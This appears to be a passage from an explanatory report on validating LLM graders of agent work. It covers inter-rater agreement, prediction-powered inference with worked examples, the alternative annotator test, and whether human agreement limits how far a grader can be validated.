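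Two of the newest models in the study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 each with the professionals. Mao concludes that testing a grader against another model would have made it look three times as reliable as it was. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed even more closely, at 0.71, partly because both used mainly two of the four labels. As with Kohli's nine judges, models can interpret a question in the same way as each other but differently from people.

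Asking the same model twice is an even weaker test. Mao's main grader, GPT-4.1, had a kappa of at least 0.91 with itself when given the same prompt again. Kappa fell to 0.68 when Mao reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and to 0.57 when Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes such as "L1" but kept the definitions. The grader evidently relied on what the label names suggest as well as on the definitions.

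Mao also found a useful test that needs no human labels. When the grader received papers that a search had found for each question, it reported some relevant follow-up for 67 of the 90 questions. When it received papers found for a different question, it should have reported none, but it still reported some for 18. An evaluator of agents could similarly pair a client's brief with the deliverable from another project. A grader that passes such a pair is probably reacting to how professional the work looks.

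The comparisons in Mao's study held up better across graders than the absolute scores. With three graders, the order of the question generators never reversed in any of the four main comparisons, though in three cases a grader gave both generators 0% and so could not separate them. Together with the results for RLI's grader, this suggests that a biased grader can often rank systems that differ clearly. It may still misrank systems that perform similarly, or a new agent whose failures look unusually good.

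### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can use a biased grader safely by measuring its bias on the very runs that the score covers. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. For a success rate, the estimate is

average grader verdict on N runs + average of (human label − grader verdict) on n other runs

with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The n runs must be a random sample of the same kind of runs, and both people and the grader rate them.

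Suppose an automated grader rates 2,000 lease summaries by one agent and passes 72%. Lawyers rate a random sample of 200 other summaries by the agent and pass 120, or 60%. The grader passes 140 of the same 200, or 70%, so it is 10 points too lenient, and the corrected success rate is 72 − 10 = 62%. This is higher than the lawyers' 60% because the grader passed a smaller share of the 200 than of the 2,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly worse.

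The variance of the estimate is

Var(grader verdict) / N + Var(human label − grader verdict) / n

If the 200 summaries include 26 that only the grader passed and 6 that only the lawyers passed, the margin of error is 5.7 points. With the lawyers' ratings alone, it would be 6.8 points, and the lawyers would need to rate about 280 summaries to reduce it to 5.7. The grader's 2,000 verdicts therefore reduce the margin as much as about 80 more ratings by a lawyer, which would take 40 hours at half an hour each.

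Some graders don't reduce the number of human labels needed. Im's grader passed 95.6% of all runs, but in the weighted sample, 39.9% of runs were wrongly passed and 1.8% were wrongly failed. The corrected success rate is 95.6 − 39.9 + 1.8 = 57.5%, close to the 56.8% from the human labels alone. The correction removes the grader's bias, but including its 2,160 verdicts makes the estimate less precise. If we ignore the weighting and the repeated tasks, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 9.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the human labels alone.

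RLI's grader would have the same problem. If people rated a random sample of 60 of GPT-5.5's projects, their ratings alone would give a margin of error of about 6 points. Adding the grader's verdicts would raise the margin to at least 8. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, calculated from the sample. For a poor grader, the weight is close to 0 and the result is nearly the same as using the human ratings alone.

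When successes are rare, the grader may be better used to choose which projects people rate. The grader passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and rejected 197. People could rate all 43 passes and a random 50 of the rejections, which is 93 projects instead of 240. If they accepted 11 of the 43 and 1 of the 50, the estimate would be 11 + 197/50 = 14.9 successes, or 6.2%. This estimate would be rough, because the one success among the sampled rejections would count as about four.

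Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct, so if the raters miss a fault, the corrected score won't account for it. The evaluator also needs a new human sample for each agent, as RLI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows. The method therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed but does not eliminate them.

### The alternative annotator test

An evaluator may also want to know whether a grader could replace one of the raters. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a test for this called the alternative annotator test. It requires at least three people to rate the same items. Suppose three lawyers, A, B and C, have each rated the same 100 lease summaries.

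1. Set lawyer A aside. For each summary, check whether A's label or the grader's is closer to the labels of B and C.
2. Count the results. Suppose the grader is closer on 12 summaries, A is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the grader does at least as well as A on 82% of summaries, and A does at least as well as the grader on 88%.
3. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because the grader is cheaper and faster. The test's inventors suggest 20 points when the raters are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers. With 20 points, the question is whether the grader's 82% is significantly above 68%. It is (p is about 0.006), so the grader wins against A.
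4. Repeat this for B and C, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the lawyers.

Whether the grader passes depends on the allowance. With 10 points instead of 20, it would have to be significantly above 78%, and its 82% would not be enough (p is about 0.23). A larger allowance for experts makes sense because their time costs more, but it also lets a grader pass while being noticeably worse than the people it replaces.

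More seriously, the test ignores the direction of errors. Suppose 50 of the 100 summaries are good. Each lawyer makes ten mistakes, five in each direction, so each passes 50. The grader also makes ten mistakes, but always by passing a bad summary, so it passes 60. It agrees with the lawyers about as often as they agree with each other, and it could pass the test while adding ten points to the agent's score. Evaluators should therefore also compare the grader's pass rate with the lawyers', separately for each agent.

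Vague labels also make the test easier to pass, because when raters hardly agree with each other, a grader doesn't have to be very good to do as well as one of them. Im, Mao, and Li, Paik and Sui each had only two human raters, too few for this test. RLI and UPHELD both collect enough ratings per item.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The low agreement between people limits what an evaluator can prove about a grader, because nobody can validate a grader against labels that people can't reproduce. Mao writes that it "caps everything" for this reason, but a grader can still agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and it can also be more accurate than they are.

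If two raters each have probability r of labeling a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree with each other with probability r² + (1 − r)². The students in the study by Wang and colleagues agreed 88.4% of the time, which corresponds to an r of 93.8%. A perfect grader would then agree with each student 93.8% of the time, more often than the students agreed with each other.

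By the same arithmetic, the best grader in that study was probably no more accurate than a single student. Its 90.9% is the rate at which it matched the final labels, which the students had discussed wherever they disagreed. The students' 88.4% isn't directly comparable, because it is the rate at which two students matched each other, and either could be wrong. A single student would match the correct label about 93.8% of the time, or less often if the students shared some mistakes.

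Kappa follows a similar rule. If two raters are equally accurate, make independent errors, and are neither too strict nor too lenient, a perfect grader's kappa with either of them is the square root of their kappa with each other. The raters in Im's study had a kappa of 0.306 on the policy labels, so under these assumptions a perfect grader's kappa with either rater would be 0.55, which counts as "moderate" on the usual scale.

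People may usually agree with a grader when it passes a run, but the grader can still give a poor estimate of how often agents succeed. Wang and colleagues combined six graders based on GPT-5-mini and varied how many had to vote for success. With at least three votes, 90.0% of the runs that passed were real successes, and the panel found 93.3% of all successes. With at least five votes, the figures were 95.1% and 67.4%. These figures imply success rates of about 55% under the first rule and 37% under the second, compared with a true rate of 52.8%. The stricter panel's passes are more trustworthy, but its estimate of the success rate is much worse. Across 30 graders, the share of passes that were correct had no relation to how well a grader ranked the agents.

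An evaluator can check whether a grader has become better than its raters by giving the runs on which they disagree to an expert who has more time, without saying which verdict came from whom. If the expert opens every file and agrees with the grader in 35 of 50 cases, the human labels are no longer a good standard for testing it. The expert should also see some runs that both the raters and the grader passed, in case both missed the same fault.
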